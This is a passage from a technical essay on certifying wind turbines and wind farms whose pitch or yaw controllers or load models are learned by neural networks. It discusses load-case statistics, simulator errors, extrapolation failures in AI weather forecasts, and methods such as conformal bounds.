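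The increases in tower loads are more serious because they also occurred in ordinary operating winds. With the fatigue exponent of 5 that Didier and colleagues use, the three increases make fatigue damage accumulate 2.4, 3.3 and 8.7 times as fast as under the PI controller. A tower with little spare fatigue life would fail the load calculation.

The reward helps to explain this. It contains no term for tower loads. It does penalise platform motion, but only weakly. With the published formula and units, a generator-speed error of 1 radian per second reduces the reward by 1.5 points, whereas tilting at 0.3 degrees per second, a typical value in the tests, reduces it by about 0.0004. In practice, the reward therefore did almost nothing to discourage platform motion. Didier and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for structural fatigue. A certifier can learn a good deal from the reward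 formula without examining the network itself.

### Networks that direct a farm

Much of the newer work concerns wind farms. *WFCRL* (Bizon Monroc, Bušić and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of simulated farms on which researchers can compare learned controllers. It connects to two simulators, FLORIS and FAST.Farm. FLORIS computes steady wakes for given yaw angles. FAST.Farm, which is slower and built on OpenFAST, simulates the wakes as they travel and meander.

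The difference matters because a wake needs time to reach the next turbine. If two turbines with 126-metre rotors stand six diameters apart, air moving at 10 metres per second takes about 76 seconds to cover the distance, and a wake moves more slowly. In FLORIS, a change of yaw affects the downwind turbine at once, so training there doesn't expose a controller to this delay.

Bizon Monroc and colleagues trained networks in FLORIS and ran them in FAST.Farm. Some networks trained in constant wind did poorly with FAST.Farm's noisier wind measurements, and training in varied winds, or with information shared between turbines, helped more than it had in FLORIS. They also trained some networks for a further simulated day in FAST.Farm, and concluded that adapting to unfamiliar dynamics is difficult. According to their review, researchers had tested most earlier farm controllers in the same environment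 they had trained them in, so it is unclear whether those controllers would be useful, or even safe, on a real farm. Researchers have compared FAST.Farm extensively with measurements, but Bizon Monroc and colleagues knew of no study that checked whether yaw settings optimised in it work as well on a real farm.

More recent projects have begun to separate training from testing. *Noise Steering* (2026) trains a network in FLORIS to set yaw angles and power limits while keeping turbine noise within bounds, then runs it in FAST.Farm in constant and turbulent wind. The network updates these settings every three seconds, and the turbines' own controllers act continuously in between. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) tests a learned farm controller in a wind tunnel with changing wind directions. The controller is trained offline, which means it learns from recorded data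 without experimenting on the turbines.

Bizon Monroc and colleagues point out that such experiments would be expensive on a working farm, because the operator pays for every poor setting the network tries. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses expert demonstrations to speed up the learning.

Other researchers put loads into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Power Allocation and Load Mitigation in Wind Farm* (Wu, Badihi and colleagues, 2024) divides a farm's required power among its turbines based on shaft torque and tower bending. *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the increase in fatigue load, which a learned model estimates.

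### How far this is from certification

None of these studies reports a full set of design load cases. The tests of pitch control cover normal production in a few wind conditions, without the grid losses, stuck blades and emergency stops that make up much of DTU's list. This is usual in research, which aims to show that a method works at all, but the published comparisons therefore provide almost no evidence about extreme loads. There is no known type certificate for a turbine with a learned controller.

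An older experiment on a very different machine, a tokamak, shows that a controller trained in a physics simulator can work on real hardware without further training. A tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and the plasma is unstable without constant control. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained in a simulator of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network then commanded the machine's 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the plasma in several shapes. The researchers knew that their simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, so they designed the training to steer the network away from them.

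That was a demanding test of the simulator, but an experiment needs much weaker evidence than a certificate does. A run at TCV lasts a few seconds, and if the controller loses the plasma, the physicists can study the recording and try again. A type certificate covers every turbine of a model for twenty years, and the turbines run mostly with nobody nearby.

### The same checks with a network inside

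A learned controller can technically be run through the load cases. Didier and colleagues exported their trained network from MATLAB, rewrote it in C++ and compiled it as a shared library. The PI controller ran on the test computer in the same form. A certifier could load such a library into its own simulation code.

The certifier could even take the older route and rewrite the controller from documents, because a frozen network is a list of weights and a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Didier and colleagues count 1,797 adjustable numbers in the network that commands the blades. A certifier might reproduce it more exactly than Germanischer Lloyd reproduced NREL's supposed PID controller. The rewrite would catch errors in the surrounding program, such as a sensor value scaled to the wrong range, but it would copy any faulty behavior the network learned in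 training.

The certifier would also have to check that the network runs the way its designers tested it. During training, the network of Didier and colleagues chose its actions partly at random, to explore. They switched the randomness off for the evaluation, so the same inputs always give the same command. The interval between actions also changed, from 0.0125 seconds in training to 0.057 seconds in the basin, which corresponds to 0.32 seconds at full scale. The controller still worked, but a load calculation at one interval would be weak evidence for a turbine that uses another.

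In *Reinforcement learning to maximise wind turbine energy generation*, the network received a large penalty in training whenever it tried to leave the permitted range of yaw, pitch or rotor speed, and the simulator cancelled the forbidden action. In validation the network could take any action, because it was assumed to have learned the limits. That assumption would be unacceptable for a certified turbine, and it is unnecessary because a few lines of conventional code can enforce a limit on a command.

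The prototype measurements remain as useful as before, as long as the prototype runs the same frozen network. If the network strains the tower in ordinary winds, strain gauges will show it within weeks, but rare misbehaviour is harder to detect.

### What 216 successful runs prove

Suppose a controller misbehaves in a fraction p of all ten-minute periods, and engineers simulate n independent periods drawn at random from the turbine's life. The probability that they see no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, they set this equal to 0.05:

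(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

DTU's list has 216 runs of normal production. Even if none of them shows a problem, the failure rate could be as high as about 1.4 percent per run. Twenty years contain about 1.05 million ten-minute periods, so some 14,500 of them could still have problems. The bound is much weaker for any particular wind speed. Only eighteen runs are at 14 metres per second, so even if all of them pass, the failure rate at that speed could plausibly be 15 percent.

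More computing helps only up to a point. To show with the same confidence that a turbine will average less than one bad period in its life, engineers would need about 3.2 million clean runs, or sixty years of simulated time. If every bad period destroyed the turbine, showing that it meets the annual failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ behind the current standard would take 3/(5 × 10⁻⁴), or 6,000, simulated years without a bad period. A large computer cluster might manage that with a fast code, but the result would then depend on whether the code models very rare events correctly.

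The same arithmetic applies to a PI controller, but certifiers have never relied on it. They accept 216 runs because they also know the control rule, its stability margins and the record of thousands of similar turbines. When a network replaces the rule, certifiers have to rely more on the runs, and 216 are too few for that.

### Does severity replace sampling?

An experienced loads engineer would object that the standard chooses load cases for their severity, not at random, and that a turbine that survives the fifty-year gust should survive ordinary wind. On this view the 3/n bound is irrelevant, because the load cases were never meant to estimate a failure probability.

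The objection is a strong one. A controller can do only as much harm as its actuators allow, and the list already includes a fault close to the worst possible command, in which all three blades turn at full speed towards the angle that catches the most wind. A turbine that can withstand this can probably withstand one wild command from a network. The available studies also give the objection some support. The network of Coquelet and colleagues fell behind in the strongest turbulence, and the tower loads reported by Didier and colleagues rose most in the strongest wind, so harsh tests would have exposed both weaknesses.

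But those networks had trained in milder conditions than the ones in which they did badly. A network tends to be least reliable in conditions far from its training data, and those are severe weather only if it trained in mild weather. If a manufacturer trains a network on storms and gusts because the certifier will test it in them, the network may be least reliable in some unremarkable combination of moderate wind, an unusual wave and a slightly fast rotor.

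If such a combination occurs in one ten-minute period in 10,000, the turbine will experience it about 105 times in twenty years. The 216 normal runs have a 98 percent chance of missing it, and the extreme gusts may never produce anything close to it.

The runaway-blade case doesn't fully cover this either. Designers may leave the case out if they have a redundant safety system, but that system may not react to blades that are obeying the controller's commands. If they include the case as an abnormal event, it gets the lower load factor, but an event that recurs a hundred times should count as normal and be included in the fatigue calculation too.

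Severity is therefore a stronger argument about the wind than about the controller. It would be sensible to add an optimisation program that varies the gusts, waves and starting conditions to make the load as large as possible. This finds faults more efficiently than random runs. If it finds none, however, the 3/n formula does not apply, because the runs were neither random nor independent.

### Between the tested points

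Results at wind speeds of 14 and 16 metres per second can represent behaviour at 15 if small changes in the controller's inputs cause only small changes in its commands. Ordinary neural networks are continuous, but a small change in input can still cause a large change in command.

If the command never changes by more than L degrees for each metre per second, then at 15 metres per second it lies within L degrees of the command at either tested point, with other inputs unchanged. This bound is reassuring if L is 3 but useless if L is 300, because the blades can turn only 90 degrees. Engineers can compute a safe value of L by multiplying bounds for the network's layers, but the product is often far larger than the network's actual steepest slope.

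A network also takes several inputs at once. Didier and colleagues use five, and testing ten values of each would take 100,000 combinations without showing how one moment leads to the next. Simulations work as well as they do because a turbine in operation visits only a small part of this space, but a fault can push it outside that part. A proof could cover every state in a given region, which a grid of tests cannot do.

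### Training on the test

If engineers train a network on the load cases that will later decide whether it passes, it may pass without having learned to handle other conditions, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without knowing the subject.

Engineers also tune conventional controllers on the standard load cases, and nobody objects. But a network with thousands of weights can fit the particular gusts in 216 simulated winds much more closely than a PI controller with two gains and a short table can.

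The problem arises even when training and testing use different winds, if the engineers keep many versions of a network and choose the one with the best test result. Didier and colleagues trained a network for 500 episodes and evaluated it every ten, which gives about 50 versions. Coquelet and colleagues trained twenty networks, evaluated each about twenty times on ten reference winds, and kept the version with the lowest fatigue load.

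Suppose all the versions are equally good, but the measured fatigue loads scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 percent because the test winds happen to suit some versions better than others. On average, the best-scoring of 50 versions will look about 4.5 percent better than it is, and the best-scoring of 400 about 6 percent. For a blade with a fatigue exponent of 10, measuring the load 6 percent too low underestimates the damage by a factor of almost 1.9.

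Coquelet and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting the chosen network's performance in different winds and in another simulator. A certifier could do something similar with little effort by generating new random winds after the manufacturer has frozen the network. The prescribed gusts are harder to replace because the standard publishes their shape, but the certifier can vary their timing, the mean wind speed and the wind direction.

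### Errors that the training finds

New winds do not help if the simulator itself is wrong. Let T be the true performance of a controller π, and b the error that the simulator makes when it evaluates that controller. Training sees only the sum:

S(π) = T(π) + b(π)

Training in a simulator favours both controllers that perform well and controllers whose performance the simulator overestimates, and it cannot distinguish between them. A training algorithm that tries millions of actions may end up where the simulator overestimates performance most, whereas an engineer who designs a PI controller usually has no reason to end up there.

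A network trained in a code without a pitch actuator model, such as FAST in 2005, could learn to cancel vibrations with very fast pitch movements. Coquelet and colleagues modelled a realistic actuator with a natural frequency of 2 hertz and a damping factor of 0.8. If a controller commands this actuator to oscillate at 2 hertz, the blades move only 62 percent as far as commanded and a quarter of a cycle late, which could strengthen the vibration that the command was meant to suppress.

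A hand calculation can sometimes expose a suspicious result. The network of Schena and colleagues produced an average of 4.95 megawatts from a mean wind speed of 10.5 metres per second. With their rotor figures and ordinary air density, a steady wind of that speed yields at most about 4.3 megawatts. Gusts raise the average because power grows with the cube of the wind speed, but turbulence would have to be about 23 percent to explain the whole difference, and the IEC formula gives 18 percent for category B. Energy stored in the rotor may account for part of the difference in a 100-second run, so the discrepancy is not proof of an error. A certifier would still want an explanation before accepting a gain of 22 percent.

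Engineers have used a second simulation code to check the first, keeping the controller fixed. With a learned controller, they can also use the second code to check the controller. If the network performs much worse in a code it never trained in, it may have exploited an error found only in the training code, called e earlier. The test still can't reveal an error that both codes share, c, so it works best with a code built on different physics, such as the large eddy simulation that Coquelet and colleagues used.

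Physical experiments need the same scrutiny. The scale model in Nantes had no working rotor. Six propellers pushed and pulled on it with the forces that OpenFAST computed in real time from the platform's measured motion. This is reasonable, since a rotor shrunk 32 times does not behave like a large one in the air. The water, the platform and the moorings were real, so the experiment checked those independently. But the air forces came from the same code used to train the network, so if the network had learned to exploit an error in them, the experiment would have reproduced it.

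Designers can make a network less likely to exploit simulator errors by varying uncertain properties during training, such as blade stiffness, actuator delay and sensor noise, so that it cannot rely on one exact value for each. This protects against errors in the properties they vary, but not against physical effects that every version of the simulator omits.

### Retraining after approval

Manufacturers will want to improve a network after it enters service. A retrained network could go through the shorter procedure for controller updates in the amendment to IEC 61400-1, which would take a modest amount of computing.

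Retraining is rarely a local change. If an engineer raises one gain at high wind speeds, the behaviour at low wind speeds stays the same, and the certifier can concentrate on what changed. Retraining, however, can alter every weight in the network, and so change its response to situations far from the one the manufacturer wanted to improve. Similar loads in the listed cases do not show that the two versions behave alike elsewhere. The old network's service record therefore gives little reason to trust the new one, and strain-gauge measurements made with the old version no longer describe the turbine as it is now controlled.

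Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If an unsuitable network has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, and a manufacturer retrains and resubmits ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The certifier needs to know how many earlier versions failed, and should test each new version with new random winds.

Bizon Monroc and colleagues want controllers that learn in simulation and then adjust quickly to a real wind farm, because no simulator matches it exactly. This aim is reasonable, but it conflicts with certification because the adjusted controller is no longer the one that went through the load cases. An operator could instead collect data with the approved network, retrain a copy offline and submit the frozen copy as a new version. The farm would adapt more slowly, perhaps once or twice a year, but every version running on the turbines would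 have been tested.

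## When the model of the machine is learned

In most of the studies described so far, a network chose the commands but a physical simulation code still computed the result. Engineers can also replace all or part of that code with a model fitted to data, mainly for speed. *Load catalogue for site suitability assessment and design optimization in offshore wind* (Hammoud, 2024) describes conventional load calculations as highly reliable but slow, which makes projects that need many of them long and expensive. *Data-driven surrogate model for wind turbine damage equivalent load* (Haghi and Crawford) mentions two uses for such calculations: covering more of the uncertainty in wind and waves, so that designers can reduce safety margins, and running a digital twin, a model that accompanies a particular turbine through its life.

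A load surrogate takes summary statistics for ten minutes of wind, such as mean speed and turbulence, and returns a damage-equivalent load without computing how the blades moved. A learned dynamic model predicts the turbine's next state from its present state and the controller's command, so it can replace OpenFAST in a closed loop. A hybrid model uses a neural network for one uncertain term and physical equations for the rest.

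A load surrogate is also specific to one pitch controller. The simulations that produced its training data used that controller, which affected every load in the data. If the manufacturer installs a new one, the surrogate will still predict the loads of the old closed loop. Engineers must then simulate the new controller in the physical code and retrain the surrogate, which removes much of the saving.

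### Without an exact solution

The order-of-accuracy test works because a simulation code solves equations that have an exact solution. A purely learned model has no equations to solve, so engineers can only compare its predictions with data they kept out of its training.

Unlike with mesh refinement, no theory predicts how fast the error should fall as a network or its training set grows. If the error is 6, 5 and 4.6 percent with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 training runs, nobody can tell from those figures whether a programming mistake is keeping it from falling faster. Training can also hide a mistake. If a program swaps the wind values for the left and right of the rotor, the network learns the swapped relationship and does well on test data from the same program. It fails only when another program supplies the two values in the right order.

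A surrogate for a simulation code is easier to check than a model fitted only to measurements, because engineers can run the code for any input they like. The total error has two parts:

L_real − L_surrogate = (L_real − L_code) + (L_code − L_surrogate)

Engineers can measure the second part as often as they can run the code. Measuring the first part requires strain gauges on a real turbine, and training on the code's output does not reduce it.

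Physical laws hold in a learned model only if someone builds them in. Suppose a rotor is turning at its rated speed, where it stores 35 megajoules. A network might predict that the wind supplies 5 megawatts, that the generator takes 4.5 and that the rotor speed stays constant. Each number is plausible, but after ten seconds 5 megajoules are unaccounted for. Ignoring losses, a real rotor would have sped up by about 7 percent, which could be enough to trigger a shutdown. If the network instead predicts only the wind's torque and the program computes the acceleration from the torques and the inertia, the energy balance holds whatever the network's weights are.

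Weather forecasting shows that this problem is not just theoretical. Several groups have trained networks on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, and these networks now rival the best physical forecasts. In a tropical cyclone, the pressure that pushes air inwards roughly balances the effects of its circular motion and of the Earth's rotation:

g · dZ/dr = V²/r + f·V

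Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity, and f is a number that depends on latitude. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) checked this balance in forecasts by the network FourCastNet. The balance held in the ERA5 data, but it failed in the forecasts within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the training data had included strong cyclones.

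A second network is weaker evidence than a second physical code if it learned from the same data as the first. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that AI models with different architectures tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they shared training data. A certifier who trains a network on the manufacturer's simulations would have the same problem. If the simulations contain no gust with a failed pitch motor, neither network has learned what happens in that case, and their agreement reflects the shared error c. The certifier would do better to produce new simulations with its own code.

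### Extrapolating a load

The design load cases include many conditions that a turbine rarely or never meets, so a model trained on operating data has few or no examples of them. The model's accuracy in those conditions depends on whether the physics is the same as in the data it was trained on.

Below rated wind speed, rotor thrust grows roughly with the square of the wind speed. Suppose engineers train a surrogate on winds from 6 to 11 metres per second and use it to predict the thrust at 16. Many networks consist of straight-line pieces and continue in a straight line beyond their data. Such a network would predict about 1.9 times the thrust at 11. The real thrust would be lower than at 11, because the controller has turned the blades out of the wind. The surrogate could fit its training data perfectly and still be wrong by more than a factor of two.

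A turbine's behaviour also changes in conditions that are easier to omit than winds above rated speed, which no engineer would leave out entirely. In an extreme gust, the flow may separate from the blades or the protection system may stop the turbine, and the resulting loads can't be learned from data on milder weather.

Checking that each input lies within its training range is not enough. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai almost twice as much rain in twelve hours as any in the previous four decades of ERA5 data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that neither the northward wind nor the humidity was unprecedented there, but together they carried a record amount of moisture. A turbine can likewise meet a wind speed, a yaw angle and a wave that are each within the training range, but in a combination that nobody simulated.

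### AI forecasts of record weather

AI weather models are probably the best-tested learned models of any large physical system, because new measurements arrive every day and a strong physics-based model forecasts the same events. The first version of *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI models extrapolate poorly.

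Zhang and colleagues took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, for each point on the global grid and each calendar month. They collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can count many times because it covers many grid points. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

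Most of the AI models beat HRES over all weather taken together, but HRES was better for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts seemed to have a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

Two replies from October 2026 dispute that interpretation. Networks such as GraphCast learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and an average is always too low when the outcome is extremely high. Suppose the best possible forecast is 38 °C, and actual temperatures vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The days that exceed 40 °C average 41.1 °C, so the forecast seems 3.1 degrees too low on those days. On days above 42 °C, it seems 4.7 degrees too low. Selecting only record-breaking cases can therefore produce an error that grows with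 the margin by which the record is broken. HRES is a single simulated future and does not shrink towards the average.

Both replies instead tested AI models that produce many possible forecasts, and compared them with ECMWF's physical ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39 to 45 percent of heat records over land in 2022 exceeded every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for one AI ensemble and 11 to 21 percent for the other. A routine statistical correction lowered the physical ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extreme heat.

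Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physical ensemble for heat beyond the local record. For heat at least two local standard deviations above the record, the advantage was 55 to 62 percent. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the gain at that level came from fewer false alarms.

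The results for wind, which matters more for a turbine, were mixed. One of the four models beat the physical ensemble throughout, two no longer beat it for the most extreme winds at longer range, and the smallest was worse throughout. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the older comparison for 2020. The ranking for temperature could reverse depending on which data set they treated as the truth, but HRES still had smaller errors on observed wind records with either data set.

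Learned weather models can therefore sometimes forecast beyond local records, at least for heat. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds support, finding that in most cases AI models have more potential to predict extremes than physical ones. But a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world, since heat that is unprecedented in one place may be ordinary in another.

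### Cyclones stronger than any in training

A proper test of extrapolation requires control over the training data. Sun and colleagues trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. The first version was complete. From the second they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals in the tropics, which took out nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The third kept those samples but left out an equal number of others, chosen at random, to control for the size of the data set. The fourth and fifth each lacked the strong cyclones of only one ocean region, the western Pacific in one case and the North Atlantic in the other. They trained five networks on each version, from different random starting weights.

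The networks were tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hectopascals. Those with strong cyclones in their training data forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. Those trained without any strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Their forecasts of ordinary global weather were about as good as those of the other networks, so an average test score would not have revealed this failure.

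The objection about averages does not explain this result, because all the networks had the same training objective, faced the same storms and differed only in their data.

The networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean region did much better in that region than those trained without strong cyclones from anywhere. Sun and colleagues call this translocation and think it explains the Dubai forecasts. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another network, AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres of rain in twelve hours. The ERA5 value was 60 millimetres, and the local maximum in the training data was 33. The training data included storms of the same kind elsewhere, with at least as much rain. The study found no sign that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms. ECMWF's physical model also forecast the event quite accurately.

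Newer models trained with strong cyclones have improved but still have trouble with peak winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the best AI ensemble located about 90 percent of the 41 storms compared in 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physical ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate their strongest winds, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. Better data may help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. Its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

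Unlike meteorologists, wind engineers can simulate a fifty-year gust whenever they like and add it to the training data, so the surrogate no longer has to extrapolate to that gust. But they have to know which extremes to add, and they depend on the simulation code in extreme conditions, where the European comparison found the largest errors.

### Surrogates in DNV's standard

Certification rules have begun to mention learned load models. One example is DNV-ST-0437, the 2024 standard on loads and site conditions for onshore and offshore turbines. In its announcement, DNV (2024) lists surrogate models based on machine learning among the standard's advanced methods for load modelling, along with probabilistic design and ways of grouping similar turbines. In the summary *Advancing wind turbine standards*, DNV specialist Simón-Donaire calls the material on surrogates "novel notions" and places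 it among subjects that IEC standards do not yet cover.

Neither description gives a permitted error or a limit on how far beyond its training data a surrogate may be used. A certifier may also reject a result even if the method used to obtain it is included in a standard. A surrogate that helps a developer place turbines within a wind farm needs less evidence than one that supplies the largest blade load in a type certificate. For the second use, a certifier should at least see the range and combinations of the training inputs, the errors for each part of that range, and new runs of the physical code for the load cases that determine the design.

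### A learned load limit for a learned controller

Åstrand and colleagues use a learned load model to restrain a learned controller. Their simulated farm has three turbines, each controlled by its own network. Every ten seconds a network can change its turbine's yaw angle, up to 30 degrees either way, to steer the wake. A physics-based flow model computes the wake, and the learned load model estimates the fatigue load at the blade roots.

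The surrogate is a three-layer network trained on load-case simulations in HAWC2. It receives the yaw angle and the wind speed and turbulence in four sectors of the rotor, all averaged over ten minutes, and returns a damage-equivalent load. The reward for the controllers is

r = (P/P₀ − 1) − max(0, Δ − Δ_max)

where P is the farm's average power, P₀ the power under an ordinary controller that faces each turbine into the wind, and Δ the increase in damage-equivalent load. The limit Δ_max was 10, 20 or 30 percent, and one group of controllers had no limit.

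These limits are generous for a blade. With a fatigue exponent of 10, a 10 percent increase in the damage-equivalent load multiplies the rate of damage by 2.6, and a 20 percent increase multiplies it by 6.2. The comparison also uses only the highest load in the farm under each controller. If the ordinary controller gives one turbine a load of 100 and another a load of 80, the second turbine's load can rise to 110, an increase of 37.5 percent, without breaking the 10 percent limit.

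The controllers trained in 60 simulated turbulent winds, all with the same mean direction. Åstrand and colleagues then froze them and tested one set for each limit for 50 minutes in a single new wind. All produced more power than the ordinary controller. With limits of 20 and 30 percent, the loads on the downwind turbines rose less than without a limit. With the 10 percent limit, the load stayed near the limit and sometimes exceeded it. A penalty in the reward discourages a controller from breaking a limit but cannot prevent it.

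Even the loads in this test were probably estimates. Åstrand and colleagues describe a sliding ten-minute calculation like the one used in training, and mention rainflow counting only as something that could be applied during evaluation. So the surrogate used to train the controllers was apparently also used to evaluate them. If it underestimates the load at some yaw angle, training will tend to move the turbines towards that angle, and the test results will show that they kept within the limit even if they exceeded it.

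The averaging could allow this. At the permitted rate of 0.25 degrees per second, a turbine can swing from −15 to +15 degrees in two minutes and back in another two. If it does this for ten minutes, its average yaw angle is zero, so the surrogate would receive the same yaw angle as for a turbine that had faced the wind throughout. There is no evidence that the trained controllers do this. Åstrand and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may filter out the effects of yaw oscillations. They present the surrogate as a guide for training rather than an accurate load calculation, and it is a reasonable choice for that purpose.

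A certifier would need an independent check. Engineers could record the wind and yaw angles from the test, replay them in HAWC2 and count the load cycles. This would show whether the surrogate reproduces HAWC2 in the conditions the learned controllers create, which may differ from those in its training data. DTU's normal production cases, for example, include yaw errors of only 10 degrees either way, so a surrogate trained on such runs would have to extrapolate for most of the range these controllers use. Engineers could then check HAWC2 against a second aeroelastic code, and check both against strain gauge measurements from a turbine in a wake.

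### The case for learned models

Physical codes are partly fitted too, as defenders of learned models can point out. An aeroelastic code takes the lift and drag of each blade section from tables, which engineers measure in a wind tunnel and extend by formula to untested angles. When the angle of the air changes quickly, the flow separates and reattaches with a delay, and the constants that describe this effect, called dynamic stall, also come from experiments. The value used for structural damping is often little more than an informed guess, although damping noticeably affected some loads in the European comparison.

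The standard itself allows modelling choices that lead to large differences in calculated loads. Hammoud simulated a 15-megawatt offshore turbine with different wind and wake models that IEC 61400-1 recommends. Fixing turbulence at its 90th percentile gave annual fatigue loads that averaged 20 percent higher at the tower base and 6 percent higher at the blade roots than drawing it from a distribution. A surrogate that reproduces the code to within 3 percent would add little to this uncertainty.

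This is a good argument against treating physical codes as exact, but the fitted parts of a code are limited in scope. An engineer can plot a lift table and see where the measurements end. If the table is wrong in a severe gust, the simulated blade still has the right mass and the simulated rotor still obeys the equation of motion. Hammoud's comparison also involved known choices that anyone can repeat. A surrogate trained on the code has the code's errors as well as its own, and its error in an untested condition is unknown.

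A learned model fitted directly to strain-gauge data can capture effects that every physical code omits. Engineers can validate it on measurements from other months or other turbines. It may well predict ordinary fatigue loads on an existing turbine better than a physical code does. But a six-month measurement campaign contains almost no extreme loads, and a new design has no measurements.

#### Physics-informed networks

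A physics-informed network is trained to obey an equation as well as to match data. For the simple vibrating blade described earlier, the training minimises

Σ (x_net − x_measured)² + λ · Σ (m·x″ + d·x′ + k·x − F)²

where x_net is the network's prediction and λ sets the importance of the equation. The expression in the second bracket is the residual, the force by which the prediction violates the equation. Engineers can compute it at any moment, including times without measurements. This restores something like verification, provided that the equation is right and that they check the residual between the training points as well as at them.

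A small residual does not guarantee a small error, though. If the prediction starts from the correct position and speed, the largest possible error in a lightly damped structure is approximately

|error| ≤ (largest residual / k) · 2/(πζ)

where ζ is the damping ratio. At 1 percent damping the last factor is about 64. A residual of only 1 percent of a steady load could therefore produce a displacement error equal to 64 percent of the displacement that the load itself causes, if the residual kept reversing in time with the vibration. Blades and towers vibrate, so engineers should look at the frequency of the residual as well as its size. Nor does enlarging the network reduce the error at a known rate, as refining a mesh does.

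#### Ensembles

Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and treat the spread of their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. This works if the predictions differ where they are wrong, as they often do far from the training data, where nothing constrains them to match. Engineers can then use the spread to choose where to run the physical code.

The cyclone experiment shows how the method can fail. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, Sun and colleagues ran five networks trained without strong cyclones from 51 slightly different starting conditions each. In all 255 forecasts, the storm first weakened and its pressure then stayed above 980 hectopascals, but the real storm became a Category 5 hurricane. The spread of an ensemble reflects the private errors e but not the shared error c, and errors from missing training data are part of c. The AI ensembles that did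 well on record heat were trained on global weather data to make probabilistic forecasts, so their success does not mean that retraining a load surrogate five times will give a reliable warning.

#### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on the next one. Engineers keep back n simulations, compute the surrogate's error on each and sort the errors by size. To cover a new case with probability 1 − α, they use the error with the rank

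(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 simulations and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. The next load will lie within that distance of the surrogate's prediction at least 90 percent of the time. The guarantee requires no equation and holds for any network, however inaccurate, provided the new case comes from the same conditions as the 99, as if all 100 had been shuffled together.

If the simulations used an ordinary controller, a learned controller breaks that assumption because it takes the turbines into different conditions. Engineers can fix this by freezing the learned controller and then running new simulations with it. If they retrain it, they have to calculate the bound again.

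The guarantee also holds only on average. If storms make up a tenth of the cases, a bound that covers 95 percent of cases in ordinary winds and 45 percent in storms still covers 90 percent overall. Bounding very small probabilities takes too many simulations to be practical. To bound the surrogate's error at the level used for a fifty-year load, 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per ten-minute period, engineers would need about 2.63 million simulations, and the surrogate would no longer save any time.

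### Degree or kind?

Learned and physical models differ mostly in degree, because all simulation codes contain fitted parts. A hybrid model that learns only a blade's lift is closer to an ordinary aeroelastic code than to a network that predicts fatigue from ten-minute averages.

A purely learned model differs in kind from a physical code because it contains no physical equations. With a physical code, engineers can first show that it solves its equations correctly and then ask whether the equations describe the turbine. If a prediction fails, they can look for the cause in either place. With a purely learned model, they can't separate the two questions and must use measurements or simulations to answer both. That evidence is strongest where data are plentiful, but certification depends heavily on conditions where data are scarce.

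Engineers can still use a surrogate safely if its errors do not enter the design loads. A surrogate could rank 10,000 combinations of wind, waves and faults, and engineers could then run the worst 100 in the physical code and use only that code's results. The surrogate may rank a severe case too low, so engineers could also run the physical code on 300 combinations chosen at random from the other 9,900. If none exceeds the design load, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that no more than about 1 percent of the 9,900 do. That could still be 99 combinations, so engineers should also select cases by judgement, especially those with faults.

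## Proving properties of a learned controller

A controller can pass every simulation run and still fail in a state that none of the runs reached. A proof covers every state in a region, including states that nobody would think of simulating, but it holds only for a stated mathematical model of the plant.

Take a system with a single variable. Let x be the deviation of some quantity, such as rotor speed, from its target, and x⁺ the deviation one time step later:

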